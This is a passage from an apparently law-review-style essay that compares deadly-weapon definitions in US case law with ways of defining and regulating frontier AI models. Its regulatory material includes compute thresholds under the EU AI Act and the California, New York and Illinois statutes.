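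Meyers's rule would not have helped Adame. Prosecutors can use circumstantial evidence to prove that a gun was loaded, and a man who points one across a shop counter while demanding money implies that it will fire. This exposes a weakness in the majority opinion, which rests on two independent grounds. If jurors may infer that the gun was loaded, the court had no reason to hold that loading is irrelevant. The choice between the grounds matters only when the evidence shows that the gun was empty, for instance when the police catch the robber at the door and find no pellets. He would still have had a deadly weapon under Hervey's wording, but not under Meyers's.

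The best defense of the majority's view of that case is that the missing part is small and cheap, and that the robber alone decides whether to supply it. In a third opinion, Judge Johnson of the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals went further than the other two. Adame had threatened deadly force, and Johnson considered that enough regardless of Adame's "actual ability to use deadly force".

Johnson's view is hard to reconcile with a later case from the same court, the drill robbery discussed earlier with *Glover*. The robber had wrapped an electric drill in plastic bags, with a black sleeve over the bit, and a store owner who thought it was a gun handed over the money. Slaughter, in *Flores v. Texas*, found the evidence insufficient. The state's association of prosecutors, TDCAA (2021), warned its readers that they must now show that the object could really cause death or serious injury and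 that the robber intended to use it violently. Proving that he wanted the victim to think it was a gun is not enough. Judge Keel (2021) dissented in *Flores v. State*. The robber had told his victim, "I don't want to hurt you," and Keel thought any jury could take this to mean that he would have used the drill if he had to.

After the drill ruling, a Texas appeals court still relied on *Adame* in 2021 to uphold a deadly-weapon finding against a man who robbed an E-Z Mart with a BB gun. *Adame* and the drill ruling are consistent if the test is what the missing part would do. With pellets, Adame's gun could have done exactly what he was threatening to do with it, but no added part would make a drill shoot.

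Anyone who wants to class AI models by capability faces the same choice. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a user can sometimes undo that training or connect the model to tools it lacked. Such a model becomes dangerous when somebody does this, on Meyers's reading, but was dangerous all along on Hervey's. Neither judge considered how hard the missing part was to get, which may be the most useful thing for a drafter to know. Maryland's phrase "immediately useable" comes closer to addressing that difficulty.

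### Tools with innocent uses

A per se limb based on design can cover things that nobody regards as weapons. In *Prichard v. State*, Keller observed that a flyswatter literally satisfies the Texas definition because it is manifestly designed to inflict death on flies. The things a design test leaves out are a more serious problem.

California's per se class is very small. It includes dirks (a kind of dagger) and blackjacks (a kind of club), because their ordinary, intended use is to hurt people. Other objects usually have an innocent use and are excluded. The state's supreme court excluded knives in 1944.

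In *People v. Aledamat* (2019), Justice Chin applied the rule to a box cutter. Yazan Aledamat had extended the blade, thrust it at a food-truck owner's waist from three or four feet away and said, "I'll kill you." The trial judge told the jurors that an object could be a deadly weapon either because it was inherently deadly or because of how someone used it, but did not explain "inherently". The prosecutor told them that the box cutter was inherently deadly because "you wouldn't want your children playing with" it.

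Both sides later agreed that this was a mistake. Box cutters are designed to cut things, not people, so no jury in California may find one inherently deadly. Four of the seven justices nonetheless upheld the conviction because they found the mistake harmless beyond a reasonable doubt.

The prosecutor's argument was legally wrong, but most people would say the same. Chin accepted that jurors left to themselves could reasonably call a sharp blade inherently dangerous. The innocent-use test depends on what people mostly do with an object, not on how badly it can injure someone, so a blunt leather club can belong to the class when a razor-sharp blade does not. The test also favours versatile objects, since an object with many uses will nearly always have innocent ones.

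The usual answer is that the omission does little harm as long as a use limb supplements the short list. That is right about Aledamat, who lunged with a blade and announced that he would kill. It is less reassuring when the use is ambiguous, because the case then depends entirely on how strictly judges read the use limb.

California reads its deadly-weapon definition strictly, as Justice Liu's opinion in *In re B.M.* (2018) shows. B.M., a seventeen-year-old girl, quarrelled with her sister Sophia over the locks after her key failed to open the door at home. She fetched a butter knife and made several slicing motions at Sophia's legs, which were under a blanket. Sophia rated the pressure at five or six out of ten and was not hurt. A juvenile court found that this was assault with a deadly weapon. The Court of Appeal agreed, reasoning that B.M. could easily have done terrible damage to Sophia's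 face with the same knife.

The California Supreme Court reversed unanimously. Liu wrote that an object is deadly by use only if the defendant used it in a way that was both capable of causing and likely to cause death or great bodily injury. Judges may consider the harm that could have come from what the defendant did, but not from what she could have done instead, and nothing suggested that B.M. had gone near Sophia's face. The Court of Appeal had compared B.M. to a gunman with poor aim, who is not excused because he missed. Liu answered that firing a gun is often likely to kill even when the aim is poor, whereas rubbing a butter knife on a blanket is not.

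The meaning of "likely" is less settled than the result suggests. Liu cited dictionaries that define it as highly probable. Chin signed the opinion but wrote separately to say that the court had decided only that "likely" means more than a mere possibility. Chin pointed out that in a law designed to prevent harm, the word can sometimes mean less than "probable". Rules about dangerous AI models would be preventive too, and a drafter who uses "likely" without defining it should expect a developer and a regulator to argue over how probable the harm must be.

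### The drunk driver's car

Cars have an obvious innocent use, and in Texas a car can be a deadly weapon only under the use limb. Courts have found that many cars qualify, including some that nobody aimed at a victim. In 1999 the Office of House Bill Analysis' *Bill Analysis H.B. 2984* reported to the Texas legislature that judges were applying the definition to offenders who did not intend to use any weapon, so the law punished a drunk driver on the same footing as someone who tried to run a person down. The bill, by Joe Moreno, would have replaced the use limb with one covering anything used "with the intent to cause death or serious bodily injury".

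The bill did not change the definition, and Texas judges still quote the old wording. Its intent test would have fixed one failure but created another. It might well have cleared McCain, whose knife stayed in his pocket, and Glover, who used his on a strap. But it would also have missed drunk drivers who endanger others without meaning to. In 2001 the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals confirmed in *Mann v. State* that a felony drunk-driving conviction could carry a deadly-weapon finding. Mann had nearly hit another car head-on, and only the other driver's quick reaction prevented a crash.

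This left judges to decide what, besides the driver's drinking, makes a car a deadly weapon. Around two in the morning on 16 June 2012, Donald Couthren was driving near Bryan, Texas, when Frank Elbrich, who had just left a bar, stepped in front of him. Elbrich's head hit the windshield, and he was knocked unconscious. Couthren put him in the passenger seat and drove to a house to swap vehicles with a girlfriend before seeking medical care. Elbrich woke up in hospital with six broken ribs and a leg broken in two places. Couthren admitted to police that he had drunk two cans of Four Loko, which is stronger than beer. Two earlier convictions made his drunk driving a felony, and the jury found that he had used the car as a deadly weapon.

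In *Couthren v. State*, the Texas Court of Criminal Appeals struck out the weapon finding by five votes to four. Judge Richardson (2019) refused to treat every felony drunk driver's car as a deadly weapon, leaving the legislature to write that rule if Texans wanted it. Until then, prosecutors needed evidence of reckless or dangerous driving beyond the driver's intoxication and a collision, and in this case they had almost none. Couthren said he was driving about thirty miles an hour and swerved, no officer had looked for skid marks, and nobody had told the jury the speed limit. In an earlier case where the weapon finding was upheld, an officer had calculated that a normal, undistracted driver at the speed limit would have stopped 71 feet short of the other car. The prosecution also argued that Couthren used the car as a weapon after the crash by keeping Elbrich from a hospital, but the majority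 thought this had nothing to do with how he drove.

Presiding Judge Keller (2019), dissenting in *Couthren v. State*, argued that the car was capable of causing serious injury because it had done so, and that the statute does not mention recklessness.

On a quick reading of the text, Keller is right, but the argument covers too many collisions. A sober and careful driver who hits a man stepping off a dark kerb has also used a car capable of breaking the man's leg. The phrase "in the manner of its use" has to exclude some collisions, and the majority at least offered a rule for deciding which. The rule is awkward in practice because the outcome can depend on whether the police examined the road.

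California's stricter wording can be stretched in the same way. In *People v. Perez* (2018), the California Supreme Court considered a 1994 theft in Fresno. A store clerk reached into a truck to recover a stolen anti-theft device, and the passenger held his arm. Alfredo Perez, the driver, reversed and then drove forward while the clerk ran alongside, shouting at him to stop. The clerk was left with scrapes. A jury convicted Perez of assault by force likely to cause great bodily injury, and he received 25 years to life under the state's "three strikes" law because he had two earlier serious convictions. California voters softened that law in 2012 and let prisoners ask for shorter sentences, but not if they had been "armed with" a deadly weapon.

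The trial judge thought that Perez qualified for a new sentence because his use of the truck was incidental and nobody had told the voters that ordinary objects would count. The supreme court disagreed. The jury had found that Perez used force likely to cause great injury, and all of that force came from the truck, so the truck was a deadly weapon and he was armed with it. It did not matter that he may only have wanted to get away. The court's reading of the words is sound, and it presumed that voters knew how judges had long defined a deadly weapon. But a class that depends on use can end up in statutes whose writers were thinking of guns. Here, a finding about how a man drove out of a parking space in 1994 determined, two decades later, whether he could ask for release from a life sentence.

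### A birthday knife at school

All of these defendants had at least used the object in some way. Laws against carrying weapons are supposed to apply before anyone uses the object, when a manner-of-use test can't yet be applied.

On 1 April 2009, a folding knife with a two-inch blade fell out of a student's pocket in shop class at a high school in Marlborough, Massachusetts. His father had given it to him three days earlier for his sixteenth birthday. Prosecutors charged him under a statute that sets a penalty of up to a year in prison for carrying "a firearm ... or other dangerous weapon" on school grounds but does not define "dangerous weapon". The juvenile judge asked the appeal courts whether a knife that is not on the state's list of prohibited knives could be a dangerous weapon when nobody is using it dangerously.

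Justice Spina (2011), in *Commonwealth v. Wynton W.*, answered yes, but narrowly. The legislature had used a phrase with a settled meaning, so the court applied that meaning: a knife that nobody has used counts only if it was designed and built to kill or badly injure people. Some knives that are not on the list meet that description. No single feature decides the question, whether length, a straight blade, a lock or a serrated edge. The court did not rule on the birthday knife because it lacked full information about the design, but it thought the knife unlikely to qualify.

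The prosecutors had objected that a school weapons law is pointless if it has to wait for someone to use the weapon. Spina replied that a test based on potential for harm would have no limit. Courts have held that shoes, pens, chairs, scissors and sharpened pencils were dangerous weapons when someone attacked a person with them, and schools are full of these objects. Students would have no fair notice of what they may bring to class, and teachers, who commit an offence if they fail to report a violation, would have to guess what counts as one.

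Evidence of purpose can fill part of the gap. Another Massachusetts law applies to people who are carrying a dangerous weapon when police arrest them on a warrant or for disturbing the peace. Spina recounted that a woman who carried an eight-inch steak knife "for her protection" violated this law, while a woman with an eight-inch kitchen bread knife did not. But such evidence doesn't help when a sixteen-year-old has a new birthday present and no particular purpose for it.

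The better answer to the prosecutors is a different Massachusetts statute, which requires schools to warn students that they may face expulsion for possessing a dangerous weapon, "including, but not limited to, a gun or a knife". The legislature thus gave schools a broad definition with a comparatively mild consequence and kept the narrow definition for the crime that carries a year in prison. Spina found nothing irrational in that. The school had already suspended the boy under its own procedures, without needing a ruling on what counts as a weapon.

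## How far an AI model resembles a weapon

Like the birthday knife in Marlborough, general-purpose AI models do not seem designed for killing or maiming people, so the comparison with weapons looks weak from the start. *AI is Like…*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, collects 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, an advisor and a weapon. It treats no analogy as simply wrong, only as more or less suitable for a given purpose. The purpose here is to choose between a per se rule and a manner-of-use test for frontier models, so a difference between models and weapons matters only if it bears on that choice.

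### What the thing is for

In Texas, Massachusetts and California, whether an object is deadly in itself depends largely on what it is for. Frontier models have no single purpose. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 law review article, Ramakrishnan calls them "polymathic", because one model can work in many fields, and "protean", because it can be a chatbot, a tool or an agent. With so many innocent uses, a frontier model would pass California's innocent-use test more easily than most objects.

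A test based on purpose would still cover a few models. Someone who retrains a general model to write only ransomware has "adapted" it, as Texas law uses the term. But legislators mostly worry about the general models, whose most dangerous skills are also useful. Ramakrishnan cites Anthropic's April 2026 claim that one of its models had found thousands of serious flaws in the major operating systems and web browsers. Defenders need a list of those flaws to patch them, but attackers could use the same list to break into systems.

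A per se rule for AI therefore cannot be based on purpose. New Mexico's definition, which covers butcher knives because of the cuts they can inflict, is a better precedent than the Texas one. A rule based on what a model can do would work the same way and also catch many harmless uses, as Newsom complained in 2024. That breadth is acceptable if the consequence is a duty to test and report, but much less so if it is a prison term. Massachusetts made a similar trade-off with its two definitions for schools.

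### A tweet as a deadly weapon

The use limb applies whatever an object was made for, but it has mostly covered solid objects such as knives, cars and microphone cords. A Dallas prosecution is the best evidence that it can also cover information.

Kurt Eichenwald, a journalist with epilepsy, had written about his condition and had criticised Donald Trump during the 2016 election. In *Eichenwald v. Rivello*, Chief Judge Bredar (2018) summarised the allegations in Eichenwald's civil suit. In the autumn of 2016 someone sent him a strobing video on Twitter, and he dropped the device before it could harm him. On 15 December another user replied to one of his tweets with a GIF, a short looping image, which began flashing as soon as he opened his notifications. Its caption read, "You deserve a seizure for your posts." He had a severe seizure, and a second one later in his sleep.

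Investigators traced the account to John Rivello in Maryland, and federal agents arrested him in March 2017 on a cyberstalking charge. The Southern Poverty Law Center's *Hate-Via-Tweet Suspect Faces State, Federal Charges* (2017) reported that a Dallas County grand jury indicted him three days later. The grand jurors accused him of assaulting Eichenwald with a deadly weapon, which they identified as a tweet, a GIF, an electronic device and his hands. Experts told Knowledge at Wharton that this was perhaps the first time anyone had classed an electronic communication as a deadly weapon in a physical assault case.

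Neither charge reached a jury. *Feds Drop Charges Against Ex-Marine in Seizure-Inducing Tweet* (Curriden, 2017) reports that federal prosecutors dropped theirs in November 2017. In December 2019 the Dallas prosecutors replaced the deadly-weapon charge with a charge of assault causing serious bodily injury and dropped an allegation that Rivello had chosen his victim out of prejudice against Jews. The Outline's *Yes, sending Kurt Eichenwald a GIF can be a crime* suggests they did so because they expected a guilty plea. The plea hearing did not take place on the planned day, according to Fox 4's *Man expected to plead guilty for sending tweet that caused journalist's seizure*, and it is unclear whether Rivello was ever convicted. The civil suit ended in September 2020 with a $100,000 judgment on terms Rivello had offered, according to Mealey's *Maryland Man Who Tweeted Image To Cause Seizure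 Will Pay $100,000* (2020).

The case is not a precedent for calling a tweet a deadly weapon. But prosecutors often drop sound charges in exchange for a plea, and the argument for this charge is straightforward, because nothing in the wording of the Texas use limb requires a weapon to be a solid object.

The civil ruling supports the same reading, though it concerned battery, which requires physical contact, and Bredar had to assume that Eichenwald's account was true. Rivello argued that he had never touched anyone. Bredar answered that light from the screen had struck Eichenwald's retina, which turned it into the electrical signals that set off the seizure. Other courts had already accepted tobacco smoke and a loud noise over the telephone as contact. Bredar called the GIF "a physical tool". A kind caption on the same flashing background would have done the same harm.

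Bredar's reasoning applies much better to some dangerous uses of AI than to others. Malicious code that shuts down a hospital's network resembles the strobe, because it works even if no one reads or believes it. Instructions for growing a pathogen do nothing until a person understands them and does the laboratory work. A prosecutor in that case would call the pathogen the weapon, and the model would be more like a textbook or a tutor.

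In both cases the defendant would be the person who used the model. Nobody charged Twitter over the GIF, although its software displayed the image automatically. A manner-of-use test borrowed from criminal law would cover users like Rivello but usually not the developers, whom legislators want to regulate.

### Rules that apply before any harm

The Dallas prosecutors could act only after the seizure. Legislators want duties on AI developers to apply earlier, and the rules on who may buy, own or carry a gun are the closest match in weapons law. A shop can run a background check before the buyer has done anything with the gun because the relevant facts already exist, namely what the object is and who wants it.

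Assessing a model before release favours a per se rule, since nobody can judge a use that has not happened. The sixteen-year-old who was given a knife for his birthday had no particular plan for it, but a developer about to release a model has already decided who will have access, with which tools and under what safeguards. A regulator can examine those decisions, so a test based on deployment can work in advance if it judges the plan.

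Rules that apply before any harm occurs also raise more constitutional problems than laws against attacking people. In July 2020 Boston police broke up a quarrel between David Canjura and his girlfriend, arrested and searched him, and found a knife with a spring-assisted blade. Witnesses had seen him push her against a wall, but nobody said he had used the knife. Prosecutors charged him under a 1957 law against carrying switchblades, a pure per se rule. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court struck down the ban in August 2024.

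In *Commonwealth vs. David E. Canjura*, Justice Georges (2024) applied the two-step test from *Bruen*, the US Supreme Court's 2022 decision on the Second Amendment right to bear arms. The court first decides whether the Amendment's text covers what the person did. If it does, the government must show that its rule fits the country's historical tradition of regulating arms. Georges held that a switchblade is an "arm" because American colonists commonly carried folding knives. At the second step, the state cited three nineteenth-century decisions about bowie knives, daggers and similar blades, but Georges found those weapons too unlike a pocketknife. Many states banned switchblades in the 1950s and 1960s, but those bans came too late to show what the Amendment originally meant.

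The state also argued that switchblades are "dangerous and unusual" weapons, which the Amendment does not protect. Georges replied that all weapons are dangerous, and that a weapon falls outside the Amendment only if its dangerous qualities are out of proportion to its use in self-defence. Only seven states and the District of Columbia still banned switchblades outright, so he inferred that law-abiding people commonly own them.

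A developer who challenged a regulation under the Second Amendment would probably lose, since a model is not something a person carries in case of a fight. But a statute that called models "weapons" would strengthen the developer's argument. If a judge accepted the label, the state would have to find a law from 1791 or 1868 that resembled its regulation of computer programs. SB 53 uses the term "frontier model", which avoids this problem without any drawback.

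Gun licensing has fared better under *Bruen* than the switchblade ban did. The Supreme Court struck down New York's requirement that applicants for a carry licence show a special need, but it did not condemn licences that depend on objective checks, such as a background check or a safety course. The ruling does not bind legislatures writing rules for AI, but its distinction between objective checks and official discretion still makes sense for release rules, because developers can plan for a fixed standard but not for an official's discretion.

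Many gun-rights writers object to both kinds of control. They argue that a per se class punishes owners who have hurt nobody, that a vaguer test leaves officials to guess what an owner might do, and that the law should instead punish misuse after it happens. Knife Rights, an advocacy group, filed a brief supporting Canjura. Georges also drew on *Knives and the Second Amendment* (2013), by Kopel, Cramer and Olson, for the history of the 1950s switchblade bans, which followed sensational portrayals of the knives as criminals' weapons.

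Waiting for misuse is a much weaker policy for frontier models than for pocketknives, because it relies on harms being small enough to punish afterwards, and the catastrophes covered by SB 53 are not. However, Massachusetts banned folding knives that open with a spring and a button for over sixty years, and in court it had no evidence that this mechanism made them more dangerous than knives opened by hand. A per se rule for AI could make the same mistake if nobody checks that the listed feature adds danger, which is another reason to assess marginal risk, as Bommasani and colleagues recommend.

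### Copies, code and speech

Model weights are a file that anyone with a copy can duplicate, so seizing one copy, as the police seized Canjura's knife, does not remove the others. Weapons law has faced this problem with files for 3D-printed guns. In 2013 the US State Department told Defense Distributed, a Texas company, to take down its files for a plastic pistol, after people had downloaded them about 100,000 times. The company sued. In 2016 a federal appeals court refused to let it repost the files while the case went on, partly because they would stay online more or less forever, even if the company eventually lost.

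Open weights present the same difficulty, because once they are public there is no single manner of use to judge. A rule is practical only before the weights are first posted, so it must account for what a stranger could make of the model by altering it. The dispute between Hervey and Meyers over things that become dangerous once completed therefore matters more here than it did for BB guns. Copying is less of a concern for the largest models, which are hard to run because they need expensive specialised chips.

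An AI model resembles a gun less when its weights are closed, because the company can watch how customers use it. The company can therefore meet a continuing duty that would be absurd for a gun maker, which doesn't normally learn what its customers do with their guns.

The files for the plastic pistol were arguably also speech, and the main constitutional objection to release rules for AI rests on the same argument. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. A year later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another court agreed that code can be speech. But it upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did and not any idea it expressed.

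Opponents of release rules would argue that publishing weights is publishing information, and that requiring official permission first is a prior restraint, the kind of limit on speech that US courts distrust most. Supporters can reply that people write and read source code, whereas weights are billions of numbers produced by training, which nobody reads for their ideas. Under *Corley*'s reasoning, a rule about what the weights do when run has a good chance of surviving, though it is uncertain how courts would treat weights.

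A model's output is closer to ordinary speech, since users read it. In 2025, however, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold that a chatbot's output was speech. The decision came at an early stage of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a case about a teenager's suicide that was among the first tort suits over such models. It does not carry much weight, because it is one trial judge's preliminary view.

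Rivello made the speech argument too. The Dallas appeals court held in February 2020 that he had raised it too early, before any trial. Justice Molberg (2020), in *Ex Parte John Rivello*, added that it would have failed anyway, because the indictment charged a physical assault and the First Amendment does not protect speech that is integral to a crime. That was a fallback reason in an unpublished opinion, but the underlying rule is old and well settled.

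The free-speech objection is weakest against a law that punishes someone for using a model's output to commit a crime, and strongest against one that requires approval before publication. If an approval requirement is needed, drafters would do better to base it on a tested function, such as breaking into computers, than on the subjects covered in a model's output.

### Nobody holding the weapon

Every deadly-weapon case involves a person who used the object. Even the German shepherd on the Massachusetts court's list of objects "dangerous as used" needed someone to set it on a victim. An AI agent may do things its user never asked for, and the use limb of the test then fails because it depends on what a person did or intended. The drunk-driving cases extend that limb to people who meant no harm, but those people were still driving the car.

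Tort law, which compensates people for injuries whether or not anyone committed a crime, also distinguishes between what a thing is and how someone used it. Under strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities, a company that blasts rock with explosives must pay for the damage however careful it was, because of the nature of the activity, whereas under negligence a defendant pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. Renee Henson argued in 2024 that AI developers should face this kind of strict liability for catastrophic harms.

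Ramakrishnan prefers negligence to strict liability because frontier models are too varied for a rule built around one kind of danger, and because many of their benefits go to people other than the developer. A court applying negligence can weigh those benefits when it decides how much care was reasonable, whereas strict liability makes the developer pay for the harm and gives little credit for the good. This argument is strong for ordinary injuries. It is less persuasive for rare disasters, because the damages could exceed everything the company owns, and the prospect of paying would then deter it too little.

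Ramakrishnan also proposes a way to handle cases that lack a human wrongdoer. If a model behaves in a way that would be a crime or an intentional wrong in a human, the injured person could take the case to a jury without further proof of what the developer did wrong. Products liability law already treats some malfunctions this way. The proposal is a per se rule about behaviour, much like Wisconsin's clause on strangulation, and the victim would not have to reconstruct a training process that only the developer can see.

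Negligence law is not a substitute for regulation, and Ramakrishnan considers regulation before harm occurs "urgently required". He calls liability alone "in certain respects perverse" because, if courts can use a company's own research against it, the company has a reason not to look too hard for risks or to publish what it finds. The same incentive could undermine a statute whose duties begin when a test reveals a dangerous skill, unless the statute also requires the test.

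### What carries over

A comparison can influence a rule before anyone has argued that the comparison fits. The Institute for Law & AI cites a 2011 study in which people who read about crime as a "beast" recommended tougher policing more often than people who read about it as a "virus", who put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. Most people in both groups still preferred tougher policing. Calling AI a weapon would probably push legislators towards bans and prison terms in a similar way. Other comparisons also have drawbacks. If the law treats AI as a product, for instance, it may overlook risks that arise during development, before there is anything to sell.

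One way to check whether a lesson from weapons law depends on the comparison with weapons is to ask whether it would still make sense in a statute about pesticides. The advice to define the thing separately from the act that triggers a penalty would. So would the advice to settle whether "capable" covers a thing with a missing part, and how hard that part may be to get. These lessons concern drafting, and they hold for AI whether or not models resemble guns. The idea that anything in the dangerous class is presumptively bad would not make sense for pesticides, because it comes from what guns are for. Neither would the use limb's reliance on a person with a weapon in his hand.

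Weapons law also gives little guidance on where to draw a numerical line, because its per se classes mostly sort things by kind. Texas, for example, separates firearms from BB guns by what drives the shot and sets no minimum for how hard it must hit. AI models differ mainly by degree, so a drafter who needs a figure has to look to regulators who work with quantities, such as the Federal Reserve.

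## Setting a fixed line by training compute

Legislators have usually set the line for frontier models by training compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic calculation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. The European Union's AI Act sets its line at 10^25 FLOP, while California, New York and Illinois set theirs at 10^26, ten times higher.

### Why lawmakers count operations

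California's SB 53, in AGORA's copy, requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definition of "frontier model" every year. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how complicated that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer.

Developers can make a good estimate of training compute before training starts, because they choose the size of the model and the amount of training text in advance. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* (Bullock et al., 2024) compares compute with two other figures that developers know early, the number of parameters and the size of the data set. All three are objective, but compute tracks performance most closely and is difficult to manipulate. Compute is relevant to danger only because models trained with more of it have tended to be more capable.

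Compute does less well on verification. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) calls it detectable because a large training run needs many chips and a lot of power. But the paper also found that governments in the EU, the US and the UK had relied on developers' own figures, with no independent way to check them. Cloud companies already log customers' chip-hours for billing, and an inspector could use those logs, but one provider's log misses any work a developer does on its own chips or with other providers. The count is therefore easy for the developer and for an inspector who has the developer's records, but difficult for everyone else.

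### A 200-billion-parameter model

Suppose a developer trains a "dense" model, meaning one that uses all its parameters (another word for its weights) on every piece of text. It has 200 billion parameters, and the developer trains it on 15 trillion tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The usual estimate multiplies the parameters by the tokens and then by six:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP

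The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Passing a token through the model takes about two, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more.

At 1.8 × 10^25 operations, this model's training compute is 80 per cent above the EU's line and less than a fifth of California's. To reach California's line of 10^26, the developer would need about 83 trillion tokens with the same number of parameters, or about 1.1 trillion parameters with the same text. Many developers build models that use only some of their parameters on each token, and only the parameters in use count towards training compute. A model with a trillion parameters in total may therefore take no more compute to train than this one.

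The developer can check the estimate against its hardware. If it has 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and they run at 40 per cent of that speed, together they do 4 × 10^18 operations a second. They would finish the training run in about 52 days. An inspector with the chip logs could repeat this calculation without access to the model.

### The lines in current law

Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities matching or exceeding those of the most advanced general-purpose models (quoted in Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations*). The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has these capabilities, although its provider may contest this. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model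 below that line as posing systemic risk, considering factors such as its parameters, test results and number of users.

Providers must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the line, or of expecting it to, and must send their compute estimate and explain how they calculated it, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported that the rules became enforceable on 2 August 2026. The Commission uses a much lower line, 10^23, to decide whether a model that generates language or images is a general-purpose model. The 200-billion-parameter model is over both lines.

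The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) define a frontier model almost word for word as California does. It is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations." Including integer operations presumably stops developers from avoiding the threshold by using integer arithmetic. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output, and adaptable to many tasks, so a model trained only on genetic sequences would fall outside all three laws, however much compute was used to train it.

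Every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer that, with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. New York's legislators first defined these larger developers by compute, then switched to revenue, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains. Companies that only use, host or build on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

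The $500 million revenue floor reflects a developer's ability to pay for compliance more than the danger of its models. A laboratory that raises billions from investors but sells almost nothing could train a model using far more than 10^26 operations and owe only the lighter duties.

Illinois goes further than the other two states. SB 315, which its governor signed in July 2026, requires the larger developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this requirement as a first in US law. The audit does little for the verification problem, however, because a company that wrongly puts itself below the line won't hire the auditor who could find the mistake.

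### Operations after the first training run

All three states count the compute used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning ..." that the developer applies to an existing foundation model. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of examples.

The wording is less clear when two companies contribute to a model. Suppose company A trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and company B then spends 2 × 10^25 refining it. The combined total is 1.1 × 10^26, so B's version appears to be a frontier model. But California defines a frontier developer as a person who "has used, or intends to use" the required computing power, and B supplied less than a fifth of the total. B could argue that it is not a frontier developer, and A could argue that its own model was below the threshold. A regulator would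 reply that the definition expressly includes the original run as well as later changes. Both readings are plausible, and the definition would be clearer if it specified when one company's compute counts towards another's total.

The Commission addressed several of these questions in July 2025 in non-binding guidelines on how it intends to enforce the Act, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #27*. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports that providers must count all the computing that contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, including fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data (training text written by another model). According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself only if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute, so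 Company B, at 22 per cent, would not become one.

### Two abandoned definitions

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, contained two definitions of a "dual-use foundation model". One described large models that performed very well at tasks posing a serious security risk, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons, or that "could be easily modified" to do so. It applied even if the developer had added safeguards. The word "easily" makes the definition depend on how hard the missing part is to get, which the Texas judges in *Adame* left out.

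The other definition was a compute threshold that applied only until the Commerce Department wrote detailed technical conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The order's drafters set the line a thousand times lower where they thought a given amount of compute was more dangerous. None of the three state laws has a similar lower threshold, although Newsom had complained in his veto message about small, specialised models that were dangerous.

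The California legislature changed which models SB 1047 covered before Newsom vetoed the bill. The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or with enough that one could reasonably expect it to perform about as well as a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Critics said that the bill would stifle innovation, and members of the state assembly amended it repeatedly. The final version covered only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using computing that cost more than $100 million.

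Changing "or" to "and" made the extra condition narrow the coverage instead of widening it. Bullock and colleagues explain that the May version guarded against missing capable models trained with little compute, while the final version guarded against catching cheap models trained with a lot. The cost condition made no difference at first, because nobody could then train a model above 10^26 for less than $100 million. It would have mattered later, as computing became cheaper. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the compute figure, but only the legislature could have changed the $100 million figure.

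The final bill was clearer than SB 53 about fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a covered model produced another covered model if it took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

The May version could have covered the 200-billion-parameter model if its developer had used efficient methods. But someone would have had to decide what performance one could "reasonably" expect, and a developer and a regulator would probably have brought different experts. A line based only on training compute avoids that dispute but would not have covered the model.

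| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Compute line | Compute after the first run | Extra condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Enforceable since August 2026 | 10^25, as a presumption | Fine-tuning and synthetic data count, under the guidelines | None; the Commission can also designate models below the line |
| California SB 53 | In effect since January 2026 | 10^26 | Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications count | Heavier duties above $500 million in revenue |
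| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 2027 | 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California |
| Illinois SB 315 | First duties January 2027, the rest 2028 | 10^26 | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly audit |
| Executive Order 14110 (stopgap) | Revoked January 2025 | 10^26, or 10^23 for mainly biological data | No rule in the definition | None |
| SB 1047 (final version) | Vetoed September 2024 | 10^26 | Fine-tuning a covered model counts from 3 × 10^25 | Cost above $100 million, or $10 million for fine-tuning |

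### What belongs in the count

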